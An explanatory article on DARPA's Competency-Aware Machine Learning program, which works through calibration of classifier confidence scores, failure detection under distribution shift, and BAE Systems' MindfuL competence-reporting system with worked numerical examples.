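# DARPA's Competency-Aware Machine Learning program and machines that report their own competence

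## What did DARPA ask a competence-aware machine to do?

Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML) was a research program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the part of the US Department of Defense that funds high-risk research at companies and universities. DARPA announced the program in January 2019 and now lists it as complete. CAML concerned autonomous systems, which are machines such as driverless vehicles and drones that choose their own actions, and in particular those that learn from data how to choose. DARPA wanted such a system to report to the person in charge how well it would do a task, how it would do it, and under what conditions both predictions would hold.

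DARPA uses "competency" to mean competence, or how well a system does a given task under given conditions and by what strategy. A competence statement reports these things in human terms. In its solicitation, or call for proposals, DARPA asked for memory mechanisms, ways to abstract and represent knowledge, and models of the system's own behavior. The trade press wrote of "self-aware" AI, but the program did not depend on consciousness. StratML's *Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML)* republishes much of the solicitation's text, including this list.

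### Where training ends

A learned model is a computer program whose behavior comes mostly from examples, not from rules that a programmer wrote. A training procedure gradually adjusts a large set of numbers in the model until its outputs match the examples. Suppose the task is to tell people from inanimate objects in a car's camera images. People label each image, and the model trains on most of them, the training data, while engineers hold back the rest as test data. If the model labels 96% of the test images correctly, that is a fair estimate of its accuracy on new images of the same kind.

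The problem is the phrase "the same kind". Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of the images show clear daylight, where the model is right 98% of the time, and 5% show rain at night, where it is right 60% of the time. Overall accuracy is then 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 60%, or about 96%. If the car is then used in a rainy northern city in December, where half of its driving happens in rain at night, the same model's accuracy drops to 79%. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it encounters in use. Rain and darkness are conditions, meaning features of the situation that change how the system behaves or performs.

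This is the mild case, because the engineers could have predicted the 60% by breaking the test score down by condition. If the collection held no images of fog, they would have no figure for fog, and the model would still label foggy images. An ordinary learned model has no built-in signal that conditions are unfamiliar.

An autonomous system has to act as well as recognize objects, and it often learns how to act by reinforcement learning. Raytheon (2020), one of the program's contractors, described the method without naming it. Researchers tell the system what choices it has in a game and what the goal is, and the system finds the most effective ways to reach the goal by playing over and over. The result is a policy, a rule that gives an action for each situation. A driving policy might take in sensor readings and put out a steering angle and a throttle setting many times a second. The car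 might slow down on gravel every time, but no such instruction is written anywhere in the policy's millions of numbers. Slowing down on gravel is a strategy, a recurring pattern in how the system does its task, and a person or a program has to extract it from the car's behavior.

According to *CAML*, DARPA's official program page, learned systems perform well in contexts similar to their learning experiences but cannot communicate their strategies, how complete their training is for the task at hand, the factors that may influence their actions, or their likelihood of success under specific conditions. Engineers usually address this by testing a machine thoroughly before anyone uses it, a process known as verification and validation. According to StratML's copy, the solicitation called this increasingly unrealistic for end users because the learning systems and their surroundings had become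 so complex. Operators therefore have to supervise the machine and mediate its actions, which the solicitation described as a poor "economy of force".

In its March 2019 budget request, DARPA planned for one of its related programs, Learning with Less Labels, to produce algorithms that are robust to a mismatch between training data and operating data, so that models fail less often when conditions change. For CAML, DARPA wanted a system that can report where its performance falls off, whether or not anyone manages to improve it there. Field (2019), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, linked CAML to DARPA's efforts to open the "black box" of machine learning by explaining why a system produced a given result. The two are connected, but an operator deciding whether to send a drone needs a forecast of its performance more than an explanation of a past result.

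### Two cars at night in the rain

*Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019), DARPA's public announcement of 31 January, gives the example of a rider choosing between two self-driving vehicles for a trip at night in the rain. The first vehicle reports that in these conditions it can tell a person from an inanimate object with 90% accuracy, and that it has done so more than 1,000 times. The second reports 99% accuracy, but fewer than 100 attempts. According to the announcement, this information lets the rider make an informed decision, though it does not specify which vehicle an informed rider would choose.

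A percentage alone doesn't show how much evidence supports it. The usual way to show this is a 95% interval, a range computed by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 uses. DARPA gave no intervals, but they can be calculated from its figures by assuming that each accuracy is the share of past attempts that were correct. The first vehicle was then correct in 900 of 1,000 attempts, and the second in 99 of 100, which is the most generous reading of "fewer than 100".

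The textbook method starts from the standard error, √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the observed accuracy and n the number of attempts. It comes to 0.95 percentage points for the first vehicle and 0.99 for the second, so nearly the same. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives 88.1% to 91.9% for the first vehicle. For the second it gives 97.0% to 101.0%, which is impossible, and a sign that the shortcut breaks down when p is close to 100% and n is small. The Wilson score interval handles such cases better. With z = 1.96, its two ends are

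(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

| Past record | Observed accuracy | 95% interval (Wilson) |
|---|---|---|
| 900 right of 1,000 (first vehicle) | 90% | 88.0% to 91.7% |
| 99 right of 100 (second vehicle, upper limit) | 99% | 94.6% to 99.8% |
| 66 right of 67 (second vehicle, shortest record that rounds to 99%) | 98.5% | 92.0% to 99.7% |
| 20 right of 20 (for comparison) | 100% | 83.9% to 100% |

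These numbers involve hardly any trade-off between accuracy and experience, although the announcement presents the choice as one. A rider who cares only about recognition should take the second vehicle, because its interval, though wider, lies entirely above the first vehicle's, even with the shortest record that could yield a reported 99%.

The number of attempts matters much more when it is very small. A vehicle with a perfect record over 20 attempts has a better percentage than either of DARPA's, but its interval runs from 83.9% to 100%, which includes the 90% vehicle's entire interval. It would need a perfect record over 43 attempts for its interval to lie entirely above the 90% vehicle's. DARPA was therefore right to include the number of attempts in its example, although that number does not change the answer for the figures it chose.

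An interval can't fix a badly chosen percentage, however. The calculation treats the attempts as independent draws from the same conditions the rider is about to face. If the first vehicle made its 1,000 identifications on a single street in a single drizzle, they are worth far fewer than 1,000 independent ones. "Night in the rain" also covers everything from a damp evening to a cloudburst. And accuracy combines two errors with very different consequences, braking for a bin and failing to brake for a child. On a road where nine out of ten things in view are inanimate, a detector that always answers "object" is 90% accurate but never identifies a person. Calibration, a separate matter, is how closely a reported percentage matches the frequency of correct answers in later use.

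### The four technical areas

The solicitation, number HR001119S0030, turned this picture into four pieces of work, which it called technical areas.

The first was self-knowledge of experiences. The system had to discover the conditions it met while operating and remember them. StratML's copy distinguishes two kinds of entry in that memory. People specify some before learning starts; a designer who expects weather to matter can tell the system to log rain. The system has to find the others itself by analyzing what its behavior depends on. Finding these is harder and more interesting, because the condition that makes a machine fail in the field is quite likely to be one that nobody thought to log.

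In the second area, self-knowledge of task strategies, DARPA asked the system to analyze its behavior, summarize it into general patterns, and identify what controls it. The solicitation suggested symbolic rules as one form and gave an example for a self-driving car: "IF dirt road, THEN drive slowly."

In CAML, this rule describes what the car's learned driving policy does, rather than instructing the car as a line in its software could. The car learned to drive without being told anything about dirt, so the rule can be false. An evaluator can check it by sending the car down several dirt roads to see whether it slows, and then down some paved ones, since a car that drives slowly everywhere would also be slow on dirt. The rule also shows why the first two areas depend on each other. It needs "dirt road" as a condition in the memory, but the system may find out that road surface is worth remembering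 only by noticing that its speed varies with it. In the solicitation, DARPA asked proposers to explain how the two mechanisms would inform each other.

The rule doesn't include how well the strategy works. A car may slow down on dirt and still get stuck. The third area, competency-aware learning, was to combine the memory with the strategies, work out the system's competence for a given task, and express it as a competence statement that gives both strategy and expected performance. For the car, such a statement might be that it drives slowly on dirt roads and has finished 46 of 50 such trips without help. (These figures are invented too.) Military & Aerospace Electronics (2019) reported that this area was to end with a demonstration on a platform that the proposer supplied.

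The fourth area moved the demonstrations to military platforms. Route Fifty's *How's my driving?* (2019) named ground resupply vehicles, surveillance drones and mission planning systems as candidates. In one possible scenario, autonomous vehicles would follow a leader while monitoring the environment for changes that called for a different behavior. In another, a person would ask several image recognition systems which was best at identifying a particular type of subject, such as cars or trucks, a choice like the rider's between two vehicles. In the announcement, Jiangying Zhou, the DARPA program manager who launched CAML, posed the general questions of when to let the machine do its job, when to supervise it, and which machine or combination of machines suits the task.

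DARPA also required methods to apply to a broad class of learning systems, from object recognition to navigation and decision-making, according to Intelligence Community News' *DARPA seeks proposals for CAML program*. It did not want handcrafted solutions for single applications, so teams could not use the easiest way to get a good competence statement, which is to have an engineer who knows one robot very well write it by hand. Developing new machine learning platforms was also out of scope, so the teams were to add competence reports to kinds of learning system that already existed.

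The most consequential of these terms was that DARPA would evaluate how accurately the machine communicated its competence, "not the human-perception of the machine's competency". This choice made sense because an evaluator can compare a forecast of 90% success with what the machine then does, whereas an operator's trust depends on the operator's training, mood and previous experience with robots. But the program's stated purpose was to improve how people and machines work together by turning machines from tools into trusted partners. An accurate statement of competence can still come too late, or in a form that a tired operator misreads. The solicitation's terms for the fourth area did mention the systems' usefulness in military operations, which takes the operator into account to some extent. Otherwise, DARPA assumed that an accurate statement would lead to a better decision.

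### Timetable and contracts

DARPA posted the solicitation on 19 February 2019, with full proposals due by 22 April. It planned three years of research followed by one year of demonstrations. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Four U.S. technology companies take on self-aware artificial intelligence* listed four contracts totaling $20.9 million: SRI International ($4.7 million, 25 September 2019), Raytheon BBN ($6 million, 27 September), Teledyne Scientific & Imaging ($5.4 million, 10 October) and BAE Systems ($4.9 million, 10 October).

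Charles River Analytics' *ALPACA* describes a CAML project beyond these four, undertaken with the University of Massachusetts at Amherst and the University of Texas at Austin under a DARPA contract. The partners set out to build a system that learns to steer a robot outdoors and also learns how variables such as weather and terrain affect its competence at the task. In June 2020, UT Austin's *New DARPA Project on Competency-Aware Machine Learning* (2020) announced that the university's part was to have robots build competence models of their own perception in unfamiliar surroundings.

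Raytheon chose a simulated search and rescue mission, in which users would set the conditions and the system would recommend actions and report its competence in those conditions. Its January 2020 press release gave an example of such a report, in which the system can distinguish a person from an inanimate object at night in the rain with 90 percent accuracy and has done so over 1,000 times. DARPA had used the same figures for the first vehicle in its announcement a year earlier. They illustrated what Raytheon had promised to build, and no machine had yet achieved them.

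## Why is a calibrated confidence score not a statement of competence?

Image classifiers already attach a confidence score to every answer, but even a calibrated score omits most of what an operator needs when deciding whether to send the machine out at night. A detector that labels a shape "person" will usually put a figure such as 0.90 beside the label, which looks much like the 90 percent in DARPA's and Raytheon's example. Researchers have known for years that the raw figure is often wrong, and they can correct it with little computation.

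### Where the number comes from

A neural network classifier computes one raw score, called a logit, for each label it knows. The softmax function turns the logits z₁ to z_K into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The classifier outputs the label with the largest p_k, and that value is its confidence score. Suppose a detector has three labels, and its logits for one image are 3.2 for "person", 0.6 for "cyclist" and 0 for "bin". The exponentials are 24.5, 1.8 and 1, so "person" gets 24.5/27.3, or 0.90.

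The calculation only compares the labels with each other. If the image shows a deer, the three values still add up to 1, and "person" may still get 0.90. The calculation also doesn't use any record of how often the network has been right. Training sets the size of the logits by giving the network a penalty of −log p on each training image, where p is the value it gives to the correct label. Once the network gets nearly all the training images right, it can reduce this penalty further only by pushing its scores closer to 1, even if its accuracy on new images doesn't rise to match.

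### Calibration and how to repair it

A score is calibrated if it matches the frequency of correct answers. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition as

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

where Ŷ is the predicted label, Y the true one and P̂ the score. Of 100 answers with a score of 0.8, about 80 should be right. To measure departures from this, researchers sort the answers into bins by score and compare each bin's accuracy with its average score. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of the bins:

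ECE = Σ_m (|B_m|/n) × |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

Here |B_m| is the number of answers in bin m, n is the total number of answers, acc is the share of answers in the bin that are right, and conf is their mean score. A perfectly calibrated classifier has an ECE of 0.

Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, an old five-layer network, with a newer 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. With 15 bins, LeNet's ECE was 4.85% and ResNet's was 16.53%. ResNet was more accurate but overconfident, meaning that its confidence scores were much higher than its accuracy. On most of the other image and text collections they tried, the ECE was between 4% and 10%.

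Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides every logit by a single number T before the softmax:

p_k = exp(z_k/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

Engineers choose T after training by minimizing the same log penalty on held-back labeled images (5,000 of them for CIFAR-100). A T above 1 lowers the scores. With T = 2, the detector's 0.90 for "person" becomes 0.68. The order of the labels doesn't change, so neither does the accuracy. On the 110-layer ResNet, adjusting this one number cut the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. A correction with thousands of adjustable numbers raised it to 25.49% because it overfitted the small held-back set.

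The method assumes that the held-back images and the later ones come from the same distribution. Guo's group did this work two years before CAML began, with funding from the National Science Foundation, the Gates Foundation and the Office of Naval Research.

### The same 0.90 by day and by night

Suppose a model gives a score of 0.90 to all of 1,000 test images and is right on 900 of them, so its ECE is exactly 0. Of these images, 800 show daytime scenes, and the model is right on 760 of them, or 95%. The other 200 show night scenes, and it is right on 140, or 70%. An operator who reads 0.90 on a night image will expect the model to be wrong on one such image in ten, but it is wrong on three in ten.

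ECE can't detect this, because it averages over everything that gets the same score. The Brier score, an older measure from weather forecasting, can. Applied to the question of whether each answer is right, it is the mean squared gap between score and outcome:

Brier = (1/n) Σ_i (s_i − o_i)²

where s_i is the score of answer i, and o_i is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. (For classifiers with many labels, researchers often add up the squared gaps over all the labels.) Lower is better, and a forecaster gets the lowest expected value only by stating the true probability. The constant 0.90 scores 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9², or 0.090. A model with the same answers that gave 0.95 by day and 0.70 at night would score 0.080.

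The missing 0.010 is called grouping loss. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) splits the expected loss of a probability forecast into three parts. Calibration loss is the gap between a score and the average accuracy at that score. Grouping loss is the spread of the true probabilities among cases that share a score. Irreducible loss is the randomness that would remain even if the forecaster knew every true probability. With the Brier score, grouping loss is a variance, here 0.8 × (0.95 − 0.90)² + 0.2 × (0.70 − 0.90)² = 0.010. If only time of day affects accuracy, the model's loss of 0.090 consists of no calibration loss, 0.010 of grouping loss and 0.080 of irreducible loss.

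In real data nobody knows the true probabilities, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound on the loss. They take images with similar scores, use a decision tree to divide them into regions by the network's internal features, and compare the network's accuracy across regions on images the tree has not seen. The method misses differences within a region, so the true loss can be larger. They applied it to 15 vision networks trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, and tested on ImageNet-R, which has 30,000 pictures of ImageNet objects in forms such as paintings, toys, tattoos and origami.

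Most of the networks showed substantial grouping loss, and recalibration left it untouched. One network, ConvNeXt Tiny, was well calibrated after the correction and still strongly overconfident in one region and underconfident in another. On ordinary ImageNet photographs they found little or no grouping loss. A lower bound cannot prove that it is absent there, but the pattern suggests that the day-and-night defect is worst when conditions are unfamiliar, which is when an operator most needs the number. (France's national research agency supported this work, and CAML had no part in it.)

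### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Operators often use a score as a filter: accept the answers above some threshold and send the rest to a person. For this, the right answers need higher scores than the wrong ones, and calibration does not ensure that. The usual test is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots, for every possible threshold, the share of right answers that pass against the share of wrong answers that pass. The area under it (AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

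AUROC = (1/(R × W)) × Σ_i Σ_j [1(s_i > s_j) + ½ × 1(s_i = s_j)]

Here i runs over the R right answers and j over the W wrong ones, and 1(·) is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. An AUROC of 1 means that every right answer has a higher score than every wrong one. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) notes that at 0.5 the score carries no information about correctness. The constant 0.90 has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, since every comparison is a tie. A perfectly calibrated score can therefore be useless as a filter.

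The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) also takes accuracy into account. *ShiftGuard* (2026) defines it as AURC = (1/N) Σ_k R_k, where R_k is the error rate among the k most trusted of the N answers. The table compares three sets of scores for the same 1,000 answers.

| Scores given | ECE | Brier | AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 to every image | 0 | 0.090 | 0.50 | 0.100 |
| 0.95 by day, 0.70 at night | 0 | 0.080 | 0.72 | 0.055 |
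| 0.60 if right, 0.50 if wrong | 0.41 | 0.169 | 1.00 | 0.005 |

The scores in the last row work perfectly as a filter even though they are terrible as probabilities. The row is only an illustration, since nobody could produce those scores without already knowing the answers.

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) used AURC to compare methods that four research communities had each been testing by their own rules. The benchmark, funded by Germany's Helmholtz Imaging, covered six image collections. It included images from the training distribution, unseen subtypes of known categories, 15 kinds of image corruption at five intensities, and entirely new categories. The methods included scores from networks trained specifically to predict the classifier's errors, and scores that measure how far an image lies from the training data.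 None of these beat the plain softmax score, or its average over random variations of the network, across the whole range of tests. The distance-based methods did best only on images from categories far from anything in training.

Softmax did best in that comparison but still performed poorly on shifted images. On microscope images of tissue, the smaller of the two types of classifier tested was 94.0% accurate on familiar images and 73.9% on shifted ones. The average error rate among answers accepted using the softmax score (its AURC) rose about fourteenfold, from 0.010 to 0.143.

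Their study also shows that ranking and calibration are different. When they computed softmax scores in 16-bit instead of 64-bit numbers, many high scores rounded to exactly 1. The AUROC of one classifier with 98.76% accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.949 to 0.693. The rounded scores were already within a tenth of a percentage point of 1, so the rounding hardly affects calibration, but it removes the order among them.

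A poor classifier gets a poor AURC however well its scores rank its answers. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), on identifying molecules from mass spectra, therefore rescales AURC so that 0 is the best possible ranking of the given answers and 1 is a random one. The day-and-night scores get 0.53 on that scale, so knowing the time of day gives a little under half of the possible improvement over a random ranking. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) pairs two scores, one for ordinary mistakes and one for images unlike the training data, and finds that this can change which method comes out best. Its measure picks the best pair of thresholds at each level of coverage, so adding a second score can never make the result worse. It can for an operator, who has to fix the thresholds beforehand.

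### What happens when conditions change

If half of the images in the example came from night scenes instead of a fifth, accuracy would drop to 82.5% and the score would stay at 0.90. Real shifts are more complicated. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), from Google and DeepMind, measured how calibration changes under many kinds of shift. For images, the study took networks trained on clean photographs and tested them on copies with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, each at five intensities. The table gives the ECE on ImageNet across the 80 combinations.

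| Method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax score | 5.7% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 3.1% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Dropout (average over random partial versions of one network) | 1.7% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Ensemble (average of ten separately trained networks) | 2.2% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

Temperature scaling helped, but a T chosen on clean images did not keep the score calibrated on distorted ones. On a set of 37 million online advertisements, where the researchers randomly swapped some of the input categories, scaling made calibration worse: the median ECE was 11.3% with it and 9.7% without. In a genetics experiment, they trained classifiers on ten classes of bacteria and tested them on a mix of those ten and 60 others. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of answers with a score of 0.9 or more were right. The classifiers could only answer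 with one of the ten classes, so every answer about the other 60 was wrong.

Results from 2025 are mostly better. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with naturally occurring shifts, such as mammograms from a different scanner, retina photographs from other places and wildlife pictures from new locations. Models that started from a large pretrained network (a foundation model) were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch, on both familiar and shifted images. Ensembles helped again. For single models, the most effective step was to add a few irrelevant photographs of textures to the images used for calibration. Newer methods designed for shift did not necessarily improve on simpler ones. Improving calibration under shift often worsened it on familiar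 images, so engineers have to decide which conditions they care about more.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that the ECE of older image models rises under shift, as expected, while the ECE of current models is substantially lower under shift than on familiar images. This is partly progress, but a model whose scores are too low on familiar images will show the same pattern, because its accuracy falls closer to its scores. ECE is also an average, so a low value under shift could conceal a failure like the one on the night images. Guo and Ovadia's case for distrusting scores, based on networks from 2017 and 2019, therefore needs some revision, but only for average calibration. Methods with formal guarantees, such as conformal prediction, also depend in their basic form on new cases resembling the old ones.

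### The number of cases and the number of steps

A confidence score doesn't show how many attempts it is based on, a number that both vehicles in DARPA's example reported. If engineers correct the night score to 0.70, the operator sees 0.70 whether it is based on 140 right answers in 200 (a 95% interval of 63% to 76%) or 14 in 20 (48% to 85%).

Some calibration methods take rarity into account. Roschewitz and colleagues describe one that adjusts the temperature for each image according to how far it lies from its nearest neighbors among the network's internal features. That may give a better probability, but the probability doesn't show how much rarity affected it. Someone who reads 0.70 can't tell whether the image was a familiar type of hard case or an easy-looking one unlike anything in the data. These might call for different responses, such as a second look for the first and more training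 data for the second.

The score also applies to a single output, while the operator is asking about a whole task. Suppose a delivery robot has to get 20 successive decisions right, each with a calibrated probability of 99%. If the errors are independent, the chance of a run with no errors is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. If they are not, the chance could be anywhere from 80%, when no run contains more than one error, to 99%, when all the errors fall in the same 1% of runs.

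Errors that depend on shared conditions fall in between. Suppose one run in ten takes place in the dark, with 91.8% accuracy per decision, and the rest in daylight, with 99.8%. The average per decision is still 99%, and 88% of all runs are free of errors, but that share is 96% in daylight and only 18% in the dark. An operator might accept a difference of eight points per decision, yet it means that the robot nearly always succeeds in daylight and usually fails in the dark. Real tasks are more complicated, since a robot can recover from some mistakes, while others put it in situations it has never met.

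Researchers can instead score the whole task directly. *Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks* (2025), for example, evaluates language models' confidence estimates for each step and for the complete response. Scoring the complete response addresses the multiplication problem, but a single number still omits the conditions behind it and the strategy, both of which DARPA wanted in a competence statement.

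### What calibration by group or by decision repairs

Defenders of calibration can reply that the example is unfair because it asks for too little calibration. If engineers require the score to match the observed frequencies separately for day and night images, the model has to give 0.95 and 0.70, or finer-grained scores, and the grouping loss between day and night disappears. The two scores also stay correct under one kind of distribution shift, in which the share of night driving rises from a fifth to a half but accuracy within each group stays the same.

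*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) extends calibration to many groups at once. This property, called multicalibration, was originally meant to protect against discrimination. The paper proves that for any collection of large groups, there is a predictor that is approximately calibrated on each and only slightly more complex than the description of the groups.

Another reply is that a calibrated score, even a coarse one, is safe to act on. Suppose accepting a wrong answer loses 10 points and handing an image to a person loses 2. Handing over is better if the chance of error is above 20%. With a score of 0.90 on every image, the operator accepts all 1,000 and expects to lose 1,000 × 0.1 × 10 = 1,000 points, exactly the loss from the 100 errors. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) gives the general theorem: if predictions are calibrated,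 no other rule for turning predictions into actions does better than taking them at face value. Building on this, *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) measures miscalibration by the payoff people lose when they trust the predictions.

This guarantee holds, but it is limited to the information in the score. An operator with the day-and-night scores would accept the day images, at a loss of 400, and hand over the night ones, also at a loss of 400, for a total of 800. An operator with the constant score expects a loss of 200 on the night images, but the actual loss is 600. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021), which requires calibration only for a chosen set of decisions, includes a similar warning that its guarantee concerns the average loss over the population and not individual decisions. That average may be what matters to a company with a thousand vehicles, but it isn't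 what matters to the operator of one drone tonight.

Calibration by group corrects for averaging across conditions, provided that someone has specified the conditions, and calibration by decision prevents the harm of taking a misleading number at face value. Neither includes a count of the test cases behind a score, and grouping leaves fewer cases behind each one. Five yes-or-no conditions, such as dark, wet, crowded, fast and unpaved, make 32 combinations, so 1,000 test images leave an average of about 31 for each.

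The multicalibration theorem also covers only large groups, and only those in the collection that somebody supplies. The collection can't include fog if fog never appeared in the data. It also can't include glare from a low sun, even if hundreds of the images show it, unless a person or a program first identifies glare as a condition that affects the model's accuracy.

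## How can a system work out which conditions affect its performance?

To find a condition that nobody has named, such as glare, a program has to describe every situation in the same terms, record how the machine performed in each, and identify the parts of the description that go with failure. BAE Systems built such a program, MindfuL, with MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory under its CAML contract. BAE Systems' *MindfuL™ technology to provide transparency and build user trust in machine learning* (2020) announced the first delivery to DARPA in July 2020. The project's principal investigator gave a much fuller account in her doctoral dissertation a year later.

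Allen (2021), in *Towards Trust and Transparency in Deep Learning Systems through Behavior Introspection*, describes MindfuL as a supervisor attached to a second learning system. In her test, that system was an image classifier for a ground robot in a simulated world. The classifier had the structure of AlexNet, an image network from 2012, and estimated the probability that the way ahead was "blocked", meaning an obstacle stood within six meters, rather than "free". A simulated laser rangefinder on the robot supplied the true answer.

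### One image through MindfuL

One of Allen's example images shows the robot driving through rain toward a building on its left. MindfuL first runs ORB, a free program that finds corner-like points in an image and encodes the pattern of light and dark around each. MindfuL treats similar patches as the same "visual word" and records which of five regions of the image each one came from, so the image becomes like a page of text with the words out of order.

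The next step uses a topic model, a method from text analysis. A topic model assumes that each document mixes several topics, and that each topic is a list of words with their frequencies. Given a set of newspaper articles, it might find one topic heavy in "goal" and "referee" and another heavy in "inflation" and "bank", without any labels from a person. MindfuL uses a hierarchical Dirichlet process (HDP), which, unlike many topic models, doesn't need someone to fix the number of topics beforehand.

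A Dirichlet process is usually explained with a restaurant that has unlimited tables. The i-th customer joins table k with probability n_k/(α + i − 1), where n_k is the number of people already sitting there and α is a constant set in advance, and opens a new table with probability α/(α + i − 1). If α is 1 and ten customers sit at tables of six, three and one, the eleventh joins the largest table with probability 6/11 and opens a new one with probability 1/11. Large tables therefore tend to grow, and new ones keep opening but less and less often. In MindfuL, the customers are visual words, and each table collects words that belong to the same topic.

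If every image had a separate restaurant of this kind, each would invent its own topics and nobody could compare two images. The hierarchy solves this by making all the restaurants order from one menu, which grows by the same sort of rule:

G₀ ~ DP(γ, H)

G_m ~ DP(α₀, G₀), for each image m

H is a starting distribution over all possible topics, G₀ is the shared menu, and G_m is the mixture of topics in image m. A larger γ puts more topics on the menu, and a larger α₀ lets each image use more of them. After training, the team froze the menu, so that "Topic 9" meant the same thing in use as in training. MindfuL then describes a new image only by its proportions of the frozen topics. For the robot in the rain these might be 60% of a topic that goes with buildings, 30% of one that goes with dark scenes and 10% of one that goes with grass. (These proportions are invented.)

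These topics are MindfuL's conditions, and they have numbers instead of names. Allen's team named them by reusing AlexNet's labels, so a topic that was prominent in a simulated lava landscape was labeled "volcano". An annotator also spent about four and a half hours labeling images with ten conditions suggested by an expert, such as "dark", "shadow" and "building close". Some topics still had no meaning that a person could see. Two years later, in *Assigning semantic meaning to machine derived competency controlling topics*, Babko-Malaya, Planer and Li (2023) acknowledged that the conditions did not map directly onto human concepts, which made them less useful to an operator, and proposed generating labels automatically.

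MindfuL next compares the image with its stored experiences, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ_x P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

P(x) is the proportion of topic x in the current image and Q(x) its proportion in a stored one. The divergence is 0 when the two sets of proportions match and grows as they differ. With the invented proportions above and natural logarithms, it is 0.04 for a stored image with 50% building, 30% dark and 20% grass, and 1.20 for one with 10% building, 10% dark and 80% grass. MindfuL counts the stored images that are close enough and looks up how the classifier did on them. According to Avionics International's *Understanding Competencies of Machine Learning Systems and Building Human-AI Trust* (2020), the operator gets an alert when the divergence is statistically significant.

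For one image in the dissertation, the screen shows 8,312 similar experiences and labels the situation "familiar" and "suitable". This count looks like the number of attempts in DARPA's two-car example, information that a confidence score leaves out. But the 8,312 experiences are images from the classifier's training, so its record on them is better than its record on new images would be.

The team also simulated the camera falling out of its housing, and the count of similar experiences for the same scene dropped from about 10,000 to about 200. Such a drop is a useful warning of a broken sensor. But this was a single, drastic change, and the dissertation doesn't report whether a low count generally goes with more classifier mistakes. A repainted wall might lower the count without causing any mistakes, and a new kind of obstacle in a familiar landscape might barely change the count.

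The next two steps predict strategy and performance from the topics. To define the strategies, Allen took the outputs of the 4,096 units in the classifier's second-to-last layer for each image. She compressed them with UMAP, a method that reduces long lists of numbers to short ones while keeping similar lists close together, and then sorted the results into 11 clusters. After looking at the images, she could give a human meaning to 9 of them, such as "red objects/wall" and "shadow detection". She had defined strategies in much the same way for an agent in a pursuit game.

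These names describe what the images in a cluster have in common. The idea that the classifier was detecting shadows is a guess based on the pictures, and changing the shadows would be a way to test it.

A neural network then learned to predict the cluster from the topic proportions alone, and was correct for 30,561 of 48,000 images, or 64%. Allen compares this with 11% for random guessing among 11 clusters, but the correct figure for guessing is 9%. Always naming the largest cluster would be a more demanding baseline. She also doesn't say whether the 48,000 images were new to the network. The training set had 48,034 images, so the network may have been tested on images it was trained on. Merging the clusters that the network most often confused raised accuracy to about 85%, but the four remaining strategies were too broad to tell an operator much. With six clusters, accuracy was 73%.

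The performance predictor uses the topic proportions and the classifier's estimate that the way is blocked to calculate the probability that the classifier is right about this image. For the robot in the rain, that probability was 51%.

To identify the conditions behind such a number, MindfuL uses Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. Here the players are the predictor's inputs, mostly topics, and the payoff is the difference between the prediction for this image and the average prediction. The share of topic j is

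φ_j = Σ_S [|S|! (p − |S| − 1)!/p!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

where p is the number of players, S runs over all the groups that leave out j, and v(S) is the prediction when only the players in S have their actual values and the program averages over the others. In effect, the formula adds the players one at a time in every possible order and averages the change that topic j makes.

Suppose there are only two topics, "dark" and "wall", and the average prediction is 0.90. The prediction is 0.70 with "dark" alone, 0.85 with "wall" alone, and 0.45 with both. Adding "dark" first lowers the prediction by 0.20 and adding it second lowers it by 0.40, so its Shapley value is the average of the two changes, −0.30. For "wall" the changes are −0.05 and −0.25, so its value is −0.15. The two values add up to −0.45, the full drop from 0.90 to 0.45.

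Shapley values explain the predictor, not the classifier, so they can correctly attribute failures to darkness only to the extent that the predictor has learned when the classifier fails. In Allen's results, the classifier's own "blocked" estimate stood out among the inputs, and the topics varied little. Topic 7 was associated with unusual lighting and with the robot facing a blank wall at close range.

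Finally, language-generation software turns the results into statements about conditions, strategy and expected performance. MindfuL then recommends either normal operation or a manual override. With 10,000 stored experiences, the whole cycle took less than two seconds.

### Is 68% a good score?

The classifier was right on 45,951 of the 48,034 training images, or 96%. For 98.8% of these images, the performance predictor correctly predicted whether the classifier would be right. Always predicting that the classifier was right would have scored 96%, so the predictor did better, but these were images it had already seen.

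On the test images, which included new obstacles, the classifier's accuracy fell to 69% and the predictor's to 68%. Allen attributes the classifier's drop to the obstacles and probably to overtraining. Always answering "the classifier is right" would have scored about 69%, though Allen calls the predictor's 68% much better than chance, which she sets at 50%.

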